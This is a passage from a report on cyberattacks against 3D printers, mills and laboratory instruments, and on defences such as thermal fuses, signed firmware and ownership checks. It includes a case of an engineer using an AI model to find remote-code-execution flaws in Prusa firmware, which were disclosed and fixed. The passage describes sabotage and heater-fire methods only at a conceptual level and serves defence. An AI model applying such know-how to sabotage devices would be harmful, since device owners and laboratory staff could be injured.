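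The published version of *dr0wned* (Belikovetsky, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2017) adds that someone could build the attack into a worm that targets "specific or similar enough" design files. The worm could certainly break in and copy itself automatically, as ordinary worms do. Sabotaging designs that are only similar would be harder, because the researchers needed repeated physical tests to weaken a single propeller in a useful way, and a change that ruins one part may make no difference to another.

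A worm would also find nothing to sabotage on nearly all the computers it infected. Suppose it reached a million computers, one in 100 belonged to someone with a 3D printer, and one in 1,000 of those people printed a part that the worm could weaken. With these invented figures, it would spoil 10 parts, and most of them would probably break without hurting anyone. An AI model might recognise more kinds of part than a fixed program could, but it would still have to predict how an object it had never tested would fail. The attack is more plausible against one person or company whose parts the attacker has studied.

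Later researchers put the malicious code in the printer itself. *FLAW3D* (2021) describes a tiny program that sits below the printer's main firmware and changes the instructions as the printer carries them out. It reduced the strength of printed parts by up to half. Checking the design file would not reveal the sabotage.

The harm a hidden defect can do depends on what people print. A broken figurine or cable clip is a nuisance, while a broken bicycle part could kill someone. Lynn raises the possibility of sabotaged parts in jet engines. Such a failure could do far more harm, but manufacturers usually scan or test these parts before delivery, whereas a hobbyist may only look at a propeller before screwing it on.

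### Can owners detect an altered part?

The easiest check is to compare the design file with a trusted copy using a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the whole file that changes if even one character changes. This would have exposed the altered propeller file in dr0wned if the owner had kept the original fingerprint out of the attacker's reach. It would not detect changes made inside the printer, as in FLAW3D.

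Researchers have therefore tried to check what the printer physically does. Its motors make different sounds and draw different amounts of power depending on how they move. A computer can record these signals and compare them with what the correct instructions should produce, or with a recording of a good print. Other methods use ordinary cameras, thermal cameras or CT scans of the finished part. In 2016, Chhetri, Canedo and Al Faruque reported that KCAD, a method based on such signals, detected 77.45% of the range of changes they made to a print's speed, dimensions and direction of movement, so some attacks could still go undetected.

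Research on a different problem, the theft of designs, reports much higher percentages. *A Non-Line-of-Sight, Multi-Modality-based Side-Channel IP Theft Attack on Additive Manufacturing* (2026) reports reconstructing a printer's commands with 98.89% success from recordings made by two smartphones 60 cm away, even with another printer running in the same room. This suggests cheap sensors can follow a print closely, but it does not mean they would catch 98.89% of sabotaged parts.

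*Turning Hearsay into Discovery* (2025) shows how misleading such figures can be. Its researchers reconstructed objects from the power consumption of an industrial printer. Their reconstruction of a gear correctly included 90.29% of its volume, but it also had extra material equal to 36.79% of the gear's volume. A small internal gap would be hard to find among errors of that size. The researchers still expect that power readings could detect sabotage and locate it in the part. This may be easier because the owner already knows what the readings should be.

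Owners can also break a few parts on purpose. If an attacker has changed the design file, every copy has the same defect and one test may be enough. Malware in the firmware could alter only some of the parts. If it altered one in 20, the chance of catching at least one by testing ten would be

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

The most practical precaution for someone who prints propellers one at a time is to run each one at full speed behind a barrier before flying it over anyone. The sabotaged propeller in dr0wned would have failed this test within seconds.

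### How a printer could start a fire

A sabotaged part is dangerous only if someone uses it, but a fire in the printer can spread to the whole house. The attacker also doesn't have to know what the owner is printing to start a fire.

A printer's heater has to be more powerful than it needs to be most of the time, or it would take too long to warm up. Suppose a nozzle in a room at 25 °C needs 15 watts to stay at 210 °C, and its heater can supply 40. If heat loss rises in proportion to the temperature difference, then at full power the nozzle would settle at

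25 + (210 − 25) × 40/15 ≈ 520 °C.

The wattages are illustrative, and a real nozzle would probably stay somewhat cooler because heat loss rises faster at high temperatures than this estimate assumes. But many plastics can catch fire below 520 °C, so the printer is safe only as long as something keeps reducing the power.

A 3D printer's firmware normally controls the heater by reading a small temperature sensor many times a second and turning the heat up or down. In the classic accident, called thermal runaway, the sensor comes loose and measures the cooler air beside the nozzle, so the firmware keeps adding heat. Thermal-runaway protection is a firmware check that turns the heater off and stops the print if the measured temperature has barely risen after the heater has been on for a while, or if it drifts too far from the target.

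This protection has prevented many accidents, though some cheap printers once came with it switched off. An attacker who alters the firmware can remove it, and it can't help if the electronic switch that feeds the heater is stuck on.

A thermal fuse works independently of the firmware. Once it has opened, the heater gets no power until somebody replaces the fuse.

| What goes wrong | Protection in the firmware | Thermal fuse |
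|---|---|---|
| The sensor comes loose | Should turn the heater off | Cuts the power |
| The heater's switch fails in the "on" position | May detect the fault but can't cut the power | Cuts the power |
| An attacker alters the firmware | May no longer work | Cuts the power |

The fuse has to be in the right place and have the right rating, which is fairly easy for the heated bed under the print because it rarely needs to go much above 100 °C. It is harder for the nozzle, because many common thermal fuses open at temperatures that some plastics need for printing. Some manufacturers instead use a nozzle heater whose electrical resistance rises as it gets hotter, which limits its power whatever the firmware does.

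Home printers have caught fire by accident, so a fire caused by an attacker is physically plausible, but the evidence does not include a documented attack. FLAW3D mentions an American company that safety regulators fined after an explosion involving an industrial 3D printer that used metal powder, but no hacker was involved. Overheating can also cause harm without a fire. Rossel and colleagues describe earlier research in which one of nine attacks through altered firmware affected the air quality in the room.

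An owner who doesn't know whether a printer has independent protection can still reduce the danger by turning it off overnight and keeping it away from curtains and paper. A smoke alarm in the same room also helps, since it works independently of the printer's firmware.

### Thousands of printers at once

In two real incidents, commands from a cloud service reached many home printers without their owners' permission. Only one involved an intruder.

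On 27 February 2024, owners of Anycubic printers began finding an unexpected file on their screens. According to Bitdefender, a security company, the file contained a picture of a worm and a message from the sender, who called it harmless, warned of a critical vulnerability and advised owners to disconnect their printers from the internet. Anycubic (2024) confirmed that someone had used a flaw in its cloud server to send the printers commands to download the file.

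The intruder claimed in the message to have reached 2.9 million printers. Anycubic counted 237 affected devices and said that more than 2,000 had received the file, which is still a large number of homes to reach through one flaw. Each side had a reason to favor its own figure, but Anycubic also had the server records.

The intruder may have tried to warn Anycubic first. Tom's Hardware's *Anycubic 3D printers hacked in bold attempt to inform owners* cites a forum post whose writers said they had spent two months trying to warn the company without a reply, but they may not have been the people who sent the file. Anycubic apologised and released new firmware on 5 and 15 March. The second update removed commands that the company called hazardous, which suggests that a malicious intruder could have done more than leave a message.

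The Bambu Lab incident did more damage, although no attacker was involved. On 15 August 2023, the company's cloud service failed twice, for a total of 79 minutes. Bambu Lab's *Update for Cloud Downtime* (2023) explains that commands to start printing piled up on the servers during the fault. When the connection recovered, the servers sent them all, and idle printers started printing.

Bambu Lab's *Initial Investigation in the Bambu Cloud Temporary Outage* (2023) says some printers repeated jobs they had already finished. If the first object was still on the bed, the nozzle could run into it. TechRadar's *Did your 3D printer start printing all on its own?* (2023) reports that owners woke up to failed prints and that some machines broke themselves. Bambu Lab offered repairs and spare parts, and replaced some of the wasted plastic. Bambu Lab's two statements on the incident mention no fires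 or injuries.

This accident is better evidence of what an attacker could do than the Anycubic message, because the printers heated up and moved while nobody was watching. Signed firmware would not have blocked the commands, because they were genuine, and a thermal fuse would not have opened, because the temperatures were normal. The printers needed a way to check whether a command still made sense.

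Bambu Lab added such checks. Its servers began discarding outdated orders. The company also promised firmware that would make the more expensive printers look for an old print on the bed and the cheaper ones ask the owner to confirm that the bed was clear. It also promised to monitor the heaters continuously and turn them off if it found a fault.

Owners sometimes expose their printers to attackers by adding software to watch and control prints remotely. In 2018, SANS ISC, a group that monitors internet threats, reported that thousands of control pages for one such program, OctoPrint, were open to anyone on the internet without a password. GCVE's *CVE-2026-25505* (2026) records a similar mistake in Bambuddy, an independent developer's program for managing Bambu Lab printers. Many of its functions did not require a login until version 0.1.7.

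In these cases, the most likely loss is a day's printing or the printer itself. That is a nuisance for a hobbyist, but it can be expensive for a business with 100 printers. Such a business would also be a better target for extortion.

### A week with an AI model

The Anycubic intruder used a weakness in a server. In August 2026, Yannick Dixken, a freelance software engineer in Berlin, looked for weaknesses in a printer's own firmware. He spent a week testing his Prusa MK4S with the AI model Claude Opus 4.8 and a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program large amounts of malformed data to make it fail (Dixken, 2026, *Never gonna print you up!*).

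He reported 14 findings covering about 23 separate defects. The most serious let him run his own code on the printer's main controller, which he proved by putting a picture of the singer Rick Astley on the display. The printer was running official, signed firmware, but the signature did not stop him because he took over approved software while it was running, without installing anything new.

Dixken's case suggests that AI has lowered the barriers of expertise and time. He had hardly worked with firmware before, and he says he had never written a line of the low-level code that this kind of processor runs. *AI Hacking Has Arrived In The 3D Printing Industry* (Stevenson, 2026) goes further and concludes that these barriers have gone. But Dixken is an experienced engineer who had spent years in hacking competitions, and he could hand over much of the repetitive work but not all of it. He confirmed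 only three of the 14 findings on the physical printer, and he reported those separately from findings that rested on testing or reading the code.

Stevenson points out that an attacker first had to control the online service the printer used or intercept the printer's connection to it. A stranger on the internet could not simply pick a Prusa printer and take it over. But someone who had already broken into the service could have used the flaw to make a printer do more than the service normally tells it to.

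The attack in this case put a picture on the printer's screen and didn't start a fire, though the main controller on a printer like this also manages the heaters. The case is good evidence that AI can help an outsider take control of a popular printer, but it doesn't show whether the printer's physical protection would work.

The flaws affected 15 Prusa models, and the company knew of no attacks using them. Tom's Hardware's *Software engineer Rickrolls his Prusa 3D printer via remote code execution exploit* confirms that Prusa fixed all the flaws before Dixken published. Dixken tells owners to install firmware later than version 7.0.0. He gave Prusa his test tools so its engineers could repeat his work. Prusa (2026) had already added signed firmware to another model, the HT90, in June.

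### Mills and laser cutters

Computer-controlled mills, which cut objects out of solid metal or wood, also run on G-code. A mill can do more immediate damage than a printer, because its cutting tool spins at thousands of revolutions per minute and can shatter if it hits a clamp. In 2022, researchers at the security vendor Trend Micro tested industrial controllers from four manufacturers and found that an attacker on the network could damage a machine, stop it or change the parts it made. These controllers run factory machines, which usually have a guard and a trained operator, while a hobby mill may have neither.

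Researchers have published much less about attacks on laser cutters. These machines can set material alight even in normal use, so manufacturers tell owners never to leave them running unattended. The beam can also blind someone. Most enclosed cutters have a switch that turns the laser off when somebody opens the lid. A switch that cuts the laser's power directly still works when malware controls the firmware, but if the switch only sends a signal to the firmware, an attacker may be able to keep the laser on with the lid open.

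## What harm can compromised laboratory equipment do?

Compromised laboratory equipment could give patients wrong results, ruin samples, interrupt medical care or injure staff. Interrupted care is the only one of these harms that attackers have clearly caused, and they did it by locking ordinary computers, as in the ransomware attack on the London blood-testing company Synnovis. Researchers have found flaws that would give control of DNA sequencers to an intruder, who could then alter results or ruin samples. The evidence that an attacker could injure staff is much weaker.

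### Connected instruments

A DNA sequencer reads genetic code and usually contains or depends on an ordinary computer. *Genetic Information Insecurity as State of the Art* found that most sequencers need a network connection for maintenance, data transfer and analysis. Many laboratories also had Wi-Fi and Bluetooth equipment that gave attackers an unnecessary way in.

Liquid-handling robots move measured amounts of liquid between tubes. *A Passive AI System for Verifying Physical State on Automated Liquid Handlers* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 49% of respondents said their company's laboratories used robotics or automation. Incubators and freezers are often connected so they can alert staff when the temperature drifts.

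In a self-driving laboratory, software also chooses an experiment, turns it into instructions for the machines, analyses the results and uses them to choose the next experiment. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), these laboratories increasingly use AI agents as the interface to their software and protocols.

*Physical AI* (2026) describes InternLab, a design in which AI agents could find and use equipment at several institutions. InternLab avoids putting every laboratory under one cloud service, the kind of central control that exposed thousands of robot vacuums at once. But each laboratory would still have to check whether an outside agent is allowed to operate a particular instrument.

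### Why instruments run old software

A laboratory may keep an expensive instrument for a decade or more, long after its operating system has gone out of date. Staff also have good reasons to be cautious about updates, which could interrupt a long run or change how the instrument measures. After an update, a clinical laboratory may need to retest the instrument before using it for patients.

Illumina has roughly 80% of the market for sequencers, according to a US government complaint cited by MedTech Dive. Its *Product Security Patches* says that the company turns off automatic Windows updates on its iSeq 100 sequencer by default, because untested updates could affect the system. Illumina publishes lists of approved updates for customers to install themselves. Some of its older MiSeq sequencers ran Windows 7, and an engineer had to visit to upgrade them to Windows 10.

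This policy makes sense for accuracy, but it leaves known flaws open for longer. In May 2022, Illumina gave customers a temporary patch for a flaw in software that several of its sequencers used. The permanent fix took another 18 months to reach the MiSeq and 22 months to reach the iSeq 100.

A hospital's IT staff can't protect all of its medical devices with the same update, because the devices run different variants of Windows. *Leveraging MDS2 and SBOM data for LLM-assisted vulnerability analysis of medical devices* found 28 variants in manufacturers' lists of the software in their devices.

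### Wrong results for patients

In April 2023, the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned about a flaw in Illumina's Universal Copy Service, a program on many of the company's sequencers. CISA gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10 in its advisory, *Illumina Universal Copy Service*. An intruder could exploit the flaw over a network without logging in, and could then change the instrument's settings, software or data.

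Some of the affected Illumina sequencers are used to diagnose genetic conditions. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, warned in *Illumina Cybersecurity Vulnerability Affecting the Universal Copy Service Software May Present Risks* (2023) that an attack could make them give no results, incorrect results or altered results. Illumina itself had reported the flaw to the government, and it released a patch. Neither the company nor the FDA knew of any attacks. In July the FDA classed Illumina's response as a Class II recall, the middle of its three levels.

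The warning is good evidence that an intruder could have controlled a sequencer, but producing a believable false diagnosis would be harder. The attacker would have to change the right part of the right patient's data without triggering the laboratory's quality checks. Careless changes would probably look like a failed run. A false negative might be more dangerous than a false positive, because doctors often confirm an alarming result before treating the patient but have less reason to repeat a reassuring one.

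In July 2025 Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle claims that it had knowingly sold insecure sequencers to US government agencies between 2016 and 2023. The government also accused the company of falsely stating that its software met cybersecurity standards. According to the Department of Justice's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*, $1.9 million of the settlement went to a former Illumina director who had brought the case.

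The settlement does not prove any of this, because no court ruled on the claims. Illumina denied them and said it had fixed the software problems between 2022 and 2024, according to The Record's *Biotech contractor settles for $9.8 million with DOJ over alleged cybersecurity lapses*. The government did not have to show that anyone had broken into a sequencer. Inside Privacy reports that the government argued the company's statements were false whether or not a breach had occurred.

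### Disabled instruments

An attacker who only wants to stop a sequencer needs to know far less about genetics. Eclypsium's *Genetic Engineering Meets Reverse Engineering* reports that the iSeq 100 the firm examined ran firmware from 2018 with known flaws and did not use secure boot. An intruder with full access could overwrite the firmware to make the sequencer unusable or to hide malware below the operating system, where reinstalling Windows might not remove it.

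Eclypsium sells firmware security, so it benefits if customers worry about such flaws. Illumina initially assessed the flaws as "not high-risk", according to The Record's *DNA sequencer company notifying customers of vulnerabilities in popular device*. The two companies' views are compatible, because having to get into the laboratory's network and then into the sequencer makes an attack less likely, but repairing the damage could take much longer than restoring files from a backup.

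Eclypsium found no sign that anyone had used the flaws. According to The Record, Eclypsium confirmed that Illumina had provided a fix, but Eclypsium's own account mentions a fix only for the flaw from 2023. In March 2025, Illumina advised customers to set a firmware password on nearly all its systems, including those with no network connection (Illumina's *BIOS Password*).

The faulty firmware came with a motherboard from another company, IEI, which supplies many makers of medical and industrial equipment. Eclypsium therefore expects similar flaws in other devices, but it tested only the iSeq 100.

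A criminal who wants a ransom has more reason to disable an instrument than to falsify its results, because the laboratory would notice a disabled instrument at once and may have patients waiting. The laboratory would be under less pressure to pay if it had a second sequencer on a separate network or a backup agreement with another laboratory.

### Spoiled samples

Oxford Nanopore's MinION is a handheld sequencer that relies on a laptop or desktop computer, so malware on that computer can also affect the sequencer. *Toward security-aware portable sequencing* (Stillman, Bravo and colleagues, 2025) reported three flaws in the MinION's software. On some networks, the first could let a stranger watch a sequencing run, stop it or redirect its data. The second could give an intruder lasting access, and the third could prevent the sequencer from working.

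Stopping a run can waste the sample and the disposable cartridge that reads it. A laboratory can buy another cartridge, but it may not be able to replace a sample from a rare tumour or a patient who has since died. Stillman and colleagues also point out that disconnecting the computer from the internet during a run is not enough to protect it, because malware may already be on it.

In July 2024, Oxford Nanopore released an update that turned off remote access by default, which dealt with the first flaw for customers who installed it. CISA's *Oxford Nanopore Technologies MinKNOW* (2025) recommends installing a version later than 24.11 to remove all three flaws. At the time, CISA had received no reports of attacks.

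The absence of known attacks is limited evidence of safety, because few people were looking for them. Christina Boucher, one of the researchers, said nobody had previously examined the security of these portable genetic sequencers (University of Florida's *Security flaws in portable genetic sequencers risk leaking private DNA data* (2025)). The manufacturer sells them only for research, which limits the direct danger to patients.

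A freezer may hold samples from far more than one run. In 2020, a cleaner at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York state cut the power to a laboratory freezer, apparently while trying to stop its alarm. The university later said this ruined more than 20 years of research and caused at least $1 million in losses. An attacker who can turn off a freezer or change its temperature could do the same damage.

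The French blood service avoided such losses because it had working alarms and spare cold rooms. An attacker could silence an alarm that is run by the freezer's main software, so an alarm offers the most protection if it has its own temperature sensor and its own way to contact staff.

### The Tardigrade warning

In November 2021, the industry group BIO-ISAC warned that sophisticated malware had appeared at two biomanufacturing facilities, one that spring and the other in October. BIO-ISAC's *Tardigrade* (2021) describes the malware as highly autonomous and able to change its own form. The group advised every company in the industry to assume it was a target.

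The malware's "autonomy" was its ability, reported by Threatpost, to keep spreading through a network after losing contact with its operators' server. The term did not mean that the malware used an AI model. The security firm BioBright, a member of BIO-ISAC, thought the malware had probably developed from SmokeLoader, a malicious program that criminals had used for years.

Other analysts doubted that the malware was new. Vitali Kremez of the security firm Advanced Intel identified it as a component of Cobalt Strike, a commercial security-testing tool that criminals often misuse. He thought the attackers had disguised it with a program typical of the Conti ransomware gang, according to CPO Magazine. If he was right, the two facilities may have been ordinary ransomware targets, and the warning is poor evidence that somebody designed malware for laboratories.

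BioBright's chief executive, Charles Fracchia, replied that further tests had ruled out Cobalt Strike and that outside experts agreed, but he did not name those experts. He was about 65% confident that the malware was connected to SmokeLoader. The two sides disagreed about what the malware was, and neither described damage to instruments or products.

A breach at Oxford University's structural biology division, which the university confirmed in February 2021, is somewhat better evidence of intruders reaching laboratory equipment. Screenshots from the intruders appeared to show controls for pumps and pressure on machines that prepare samples. The university said clinical research was unaffected, and there was no public sign that the intruders had used the controls.

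### Danger to staff

Most sequencers and small liquid-handling robots have little ability to hurt anyone. A centrifuge is different because its rotor stores a lot of energy. Suppose a 4 kg rotor with a radius of 10 cm spins at 10,000 revolutions per minute, or about 1,047 radians per second. If it is a solid disc, its energy is

¼ × *m* × *r*² × *ω*² = ¼ × 4 × 0.1² × 1,047² ≈ 11,000 joules.

This is more than 50 times the energy of the falling humanoid in the earlier example. Manufacturers therefore surround the rotor with a strong casing and lock the lid while it spins. The casing does not depend on software, but it can fail. In 1998 a rotor broke apart in an old ultracentrifuge at Cornell University, and the steel shielding did not contain all the pieces. Nobody was hurt, and mechanical stress, not an attack, caused the failure.

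Automation can also make work safer by keeping people away from hazardous liquids. According to *Rise of the Robochemist* (2025), enclosures reduce accidental exposure, as do interlocks that stop a machine when someone opens it. But staff still have to load samples, clean up and deal with faults. An attacker would have the best chance of hurting someone during these tasks, especially if the interlock relies on software.

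People may be more exposed to harm in self-driving laboratories if they share rooms with mobile robots or large arms. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) includes physical closeness to equipment and dangerous materials among its safety concerns. In a laboratory that runs overnight without staff, an injury is less likely, but a leak or fire could grow before anyone noticed.

### Safeguards for AI-run laboratories

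Recent research on automated laboratories has focused on mistakes by people and AI models. Some safeguards against those mistakes would also limit an attacker, provided the attacker can't change the safeguards.

*Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes limits that work outside the AI model, using the same kind of safety filter as a humanoid robot. For a heater with a maximum temperature *T*max, a simple version of the rule is

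heating rate ≤ *γ* × (*T*max − *T*),

where *T* is the current temperature and *γ* determines how early the filter steps in. With an invented limit of 60 °C and *γ* at 0.1 per minute, the heater may warm by 2 °C a minute at 40 °C, but by only 0.2 °C a minute at 58 °C. If the AI asks for 3 °C a minute at 40 °C, the filter reduces it to 2. If it asks for 1, the filter leaves the command alone.

A heater is easier to protect with a filter than a humanoid robot is, because turning a heater off is usually safe. But the filter is still software, so the instrument also needs independent protection.

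*LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to turn written safety rules into automatic checks. The system translates a rule, such as a ban on mixing two substances, into a form that software can compare with the contents of each container. Before the robot acts, the check allows, changes or blocks the action. The researchers started with 203 rules, reworded them to make 812 examples, and measured the results in a simulated laboratory.

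| Method of translating the rules | Unsafe events | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Simple text matching | 34.2% | 72.4% |
| Language model without special training | 39.5% | 69.7% |
| LabGuard | 23.8% | 81.2% |

The paper's summary highlights a fall in the unsafe event rate from 39.5% with the untrained model to 23.8%, a reduction of about 40%. But simple text matching did better than the untrained model, and the reduction relative to text matching is about 30%. That is still a useful improvement, especially since the robot also completed more tasks. However, an unsafe event rate of nearly one in four would be unacceptable in a real laboratory, and the simulation included no attacker.

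LabGuard's checks depend on an accurate record of what each container holds. If malware swaps two entries in that record, the software may approve a dangerous mixture. Barcodes on the tubes help if the robot scans them before use and a separate computer keeps the record. An attacker would then have to make matching changes to both systems.

Cameras can check what the robot physically does. *AEGIS* (Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026) combines a check of the instructions before a run with a camera that looks for missing pipette tips, air bubbles and incomplete transfers. The system is designed for low-cost robots, which lack the pressure sensors that some expensive ones use to monitor each transfer. The camera is a poor substitute for a pressure sensor when the liquid is clear, because water is hard to see from the front. One version of the system got none of five water tests right, and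 another got one right with low confidence.

A laboratory can also require a person to approve each run. If the machine can't start until somebody presses a physical button beside it, this would stop an intruder from starting an idle machine remotely. Approval is less useful against altered instructions, because malware on the control computer could show the person a harmless version. People also stop reading carefully when they approve dozens of routine runs a day, so it may work better to let familiar runs start without approval unless they would exceed fixed limits.

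## Which technical defences work?

Unique passwords, ownership checks on the maker's servers, signed updates and separate networks make a robot, printer or laboratory instrument harder to take over. Protections that don't depend on software, such as a thermal fuse or a motor too weak to hurt anyone, still work after an intruder has taken over the software. Researchers have measured the effectiveness of few of these defences and have tested none against attackers who use AI.

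*Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) graded the evidence for 15 proposed responses to AI that finds software flaws. Only writing software in memory-safe programming languages had strong evidence. Automatic updates had moderate evidence. Isolating machines that no longer get updates had weak evidence, because it consisted of expert advice. A weak grade means that nobody except a vendor has measured the effect on real software, though the effect may still be large.

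The defences below are in the order of the six conditions for harm.

| Condition | Defences that could remove it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Rewards for reporting flaws, identity checks by AI companies | No measured effect on attacks |
| Entry | Unique passwords and keys, quick updates | Automatic updates reach computers sooner |
| Reach | Separate networks, unused radios switched off | Mostly expert advice |
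| Control | Signed updates, secure boot, ownership checks | Mostly flaws in machines that lacked them |
| Failed protection | Thermal fuses, weak motors, hard-wired stops | A long record with accidents, none with hackers |
| Exposure | Distance, guards, switching off at the wall | Simple physics, few studies |

Owners and makers of devices can do little about attackers' motives. AI companies try to keep attackers away from their strongest models by checking who their customers are, but Lbath and colleagues estimate that open models match closed models' scores on security benchmarks about eight months later. Rewards may do more, because they give someone who finds a flaw a reason to report it. DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes* (2026) reports that DJI promised $30,000 to the engineer who had gained access to 7,000 of its vacuums.

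### Passwords and keys

If every machine of a model has the same password or key, one leak exposes all of them. The Hookii lawnmowers in *Cybersecurity AI* all used the same login for the maker's message server, so the login from one mower worked for the whole fleet. The server also still had its default administrator password.

If each mower had had its own login, the first mistake would have exposed only one machine. The second mistake would still have exposed all 267, so the maker's servers need strong credentials too. Unique keys also fail if a server gives them to strangers, as Unitree's server did before it began checking ownership.

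### Separate networks and radios

Most home routers can create a second network for guests. A printer on the guest network can still use the internet, but an infected laptop on the main network normally can't connect to the printer. Kimwolf's operators used cheap TV boxes to attack other devices on the same network, so putting both a TV box and the printer on the guest network doesn't protect the printer from the TV box unless the router also keeps guest devices apart from one another. Some phone apps also can't find a printer that is on a different network from the phone.

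Laboratories can set stricter network rules. Lee (2026) points out in *Securing the unpatchable in an age of AI-driven vulnerabilities* that specialised equipment usually communicates with only a few other systems, so IT staff can list those and block everything else. If a university has 400 computers on the same network as an incubator, an intruder could attack the incubator from any of them. If the university lets only three of them connect to it, the intruder has to take over one of those three first.

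Lee works for Cisco, which sells network equipment and firewalls, but he acknowledges that network separation can fail because staff and contractors look for shortcuts and temporary connections tend to become permanent. He therefore advises even laboratories that have fully disconnected a machine to keep checking that it stays that way.

Network separation also can't block a connection that doesn't pass through the owner's router. The Hookii mower had its own mobile data connection, and the researchers found no documented way for an owner to turn that connection off. A guest network doesn't stop commands sent from the maker's servers or by a stranger over Bluetooth, either.

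Switching off a radio is more reliable. A printer that takes its jobs from a memory card, with its Wi-Fi off, cannot be attacked over the network, although a sabotaged design file could still arrive on the card. Robots often need Bluetooth only for setup, so a maker could design the robot to accept setup commands only for a few minutes after someone presses a button on it. An attacker would then need to be nearby during those minutes.

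Monitoring doesn't stop an intruder from reaching devices, but it can shorten the time they have to misuse them. After the intrusion in Monterrey, Dragos recommended watching traffic inside control networks as well as at their edges. This works well in laboratories, where an incubator that suddenly contacts 50 computers is easy to notice, but poorly in homes, where few people read network logs. An app that tells the owner when a new phone has taken control of a home robot would probably help more.

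### How a machine checks an update

Signed updates and secure boot are meant to stop an intruder from replacing a machine's firmware. *IoT Firmware Update Architecture* (Moran et al., 2021), written for the internet standards body IETF, describes how they work.

1. The maker writes a manifest, a short file that names the model, gives the update a sequence number and includes a cryptographic fingerprint of the new firmware. The maker signs the manifest with a private key.
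2. The mower downloads the manifest and checks the signature, using a public key that the factory stored in it. It also checks that the update is for this model.
3. The mower compares the sequence number with that of its current firmware. It has version 14, so it accepts 15.
4. The mower downloads the firmware and compares it with the fingerprint. If a single character has changed, it rejects the update.
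5. The mower restarts. Its bootloader, a small program that runs first, verifies the new firmware again and then starts it.

The check in step 5 matters because malware may have altered the firmware after the mower stored it. Malware could also try to alter the bootloader. *RTFM* (2024) describes the usual defence, an even smaller program built permanently into the processor. This program verifies the bootloader, which then verifies the firmware.

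The sequence number stops attackers from reinstalling old firmware, which a signature can't do. Version 12 may have a known flaw, but its signature is still valid because the maker signed it. An attacker who gets the mower to reinstall version 12 can use the flaw again. IETF's *A Firmware Update Architecture for IoT* (2020), an earlier draft of the same document, says devices must refuse old firmware for this reason. The mower has to store its version counter where malware can't reset it, for example in a part of the chip that can only count upwards. The drawback is that owners can't go back to an older version if version 15 makes the mower worse.

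Established makers seem to know about these defences. *Empowering IoT Firmware Secure Update with Customization Rights* (2025) collected information on 200 connected devices and found that commercial firmware generally updated automatically and blocked the installation of older versions, while open-source firmware typically did neither. Its commercial examples include experienced network equipment makers such as Cisco and TP-Link.

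Newer robot makers may not yet check that firmware is genuine. In *Cybersecurity AI*, a window-cleaning robot accepted firmware data without checking a signature, though the researchers sent only harmless test data. The study also examined an exoskeleton whose updates had a checksum, a short number that reveals accidental damage to a file. A checksum doesn't stop an attacker, who can alter the firmware and calculate a new one.

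Moran and colleagues call an update "essentially authorized remote code execution", because it lets the maker run any program on somebody else's machine. Without proper checks, an attacker can do the same. They also describe a stricter check, in which the device installs an update only if both the maker and the operator have signed it. A clinical laboratory could then test each update before allowing its instruments to install it.

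### What these checks miss

Secure boot limits how long an intruder can stay in a machine. Malware that exists only in working memory disappears at the next restart, and if malware has changed the stored firmware, the bootloader should refuse to run that firmware. However, an intruder who controls a heater can cause damage long before the next restart.

Signatures also don't protect against an attacker who steals the maker's private key, because that attacker can sign malware that every machine of that model will accept.

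The checks also don't help when approved firmware has a flaw that lets an intruder take it over while it runs, as happened with the Prusa printer. Memory-safe languages rule out many of the programming mistakes that intruders exploit. Google adopted them for new parts of Android, and according to Lbath and colleagues, the share of Android flaws caused by such mistakes fell from 76% in 2019 to below 20% in 2025. Robot makers can write new firmware in these languages, but rewriting old firmware takes much longer.

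An outside computer can also check the machine's software. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) describes remote attestation, in which a device proves to another system which software it is running. A laboratory could keep an instrument off the network until it passed this check. NIST's guidelines for computer firmware cover preventing unauthorised changes, detecting them and recovering from them.

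### Commands from the wrong account

These firmware checks would not have protected DJI's vacuums, because the engineer who reached them sent ordinary requests and changed no firmware. DJI's server passed messages between the vacuums and the app on separate channels but did not limit which channels a customer could use, so anyone who had logged in could read other people's messages (DroneXL, 2026).

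If the server also checks that the sender of each command owns the machine, a stolen or misused account can reach only the few machines the account holder owns, instead of thousands.

Ownership checks probably cost less per person protected than any other defence. DJI, SharkNinja and Unitree all fixed flaws in these checks on their own servers, so owners did not have to install anything. Nobody has measured how many attacks the fixes prevented, but each fix blocked the method that a researcher had demonstrated.

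An ownership check can't help if the attacker controls the server that performs it, so the machine also needs its own limits. It could require someone to press a button on it before it heats up or starts its blades, at least when it has been idle for hours. Owners who bought a robot to work while they were out would dislike this. The danger justifies the requirement for a laser cutter, but hardly for a vacuum.

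### Protection that software can't switch off

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, is the best-known example of what happens without independent protection. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and several of them died. Its makers had relied on software for safety checks that earlier models also carried out in hardware. One of those models, the Therac-20, had one of the same software faults, but its hardware safeguards protected patients, and the fault only blew fuses.

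No attacker was involved, but a safeguard that doesn't rely on software should work whether the software is faulty or malicious. Such safeguards matter most when defenders don't know how skilled attackers are, and AI has made that much harder to predict.

Suppose half of the attackers are novices, who get past a software safety limit 1% of the time, and half have an excellent AI agent and get past it 90% of the time. These figures are invented. On average, the limit fails in

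0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 45.5%

of attacks. Now the maker adds a second software limit that is just as good. One might expect the failure rate to fall to 0.455 × 0.455, or about 21%. But the attackers who defeat the first limit are nearly all the skilled ones, and they will usually defeat the second as well:

0.5 × 0.01² + 0.5 × 0.9² ≈ 40.5%.

The second limit adds almost no protection. If the maker instead adds a thermal fuse that fails 1% of the time, whoever the attacker is, the combined failure rate is 0.455 × 0.01, or about 0.5%. The fuse protects far better because its failures don't depend on the attacker's skill.

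A separate safety computer is a compromise between the two. It can handle more complicated rules than a fuse, but it is independent only if an intruder can't reprogram it. The Triton attackers reached the safety controllers of the Saudi plant over a network.

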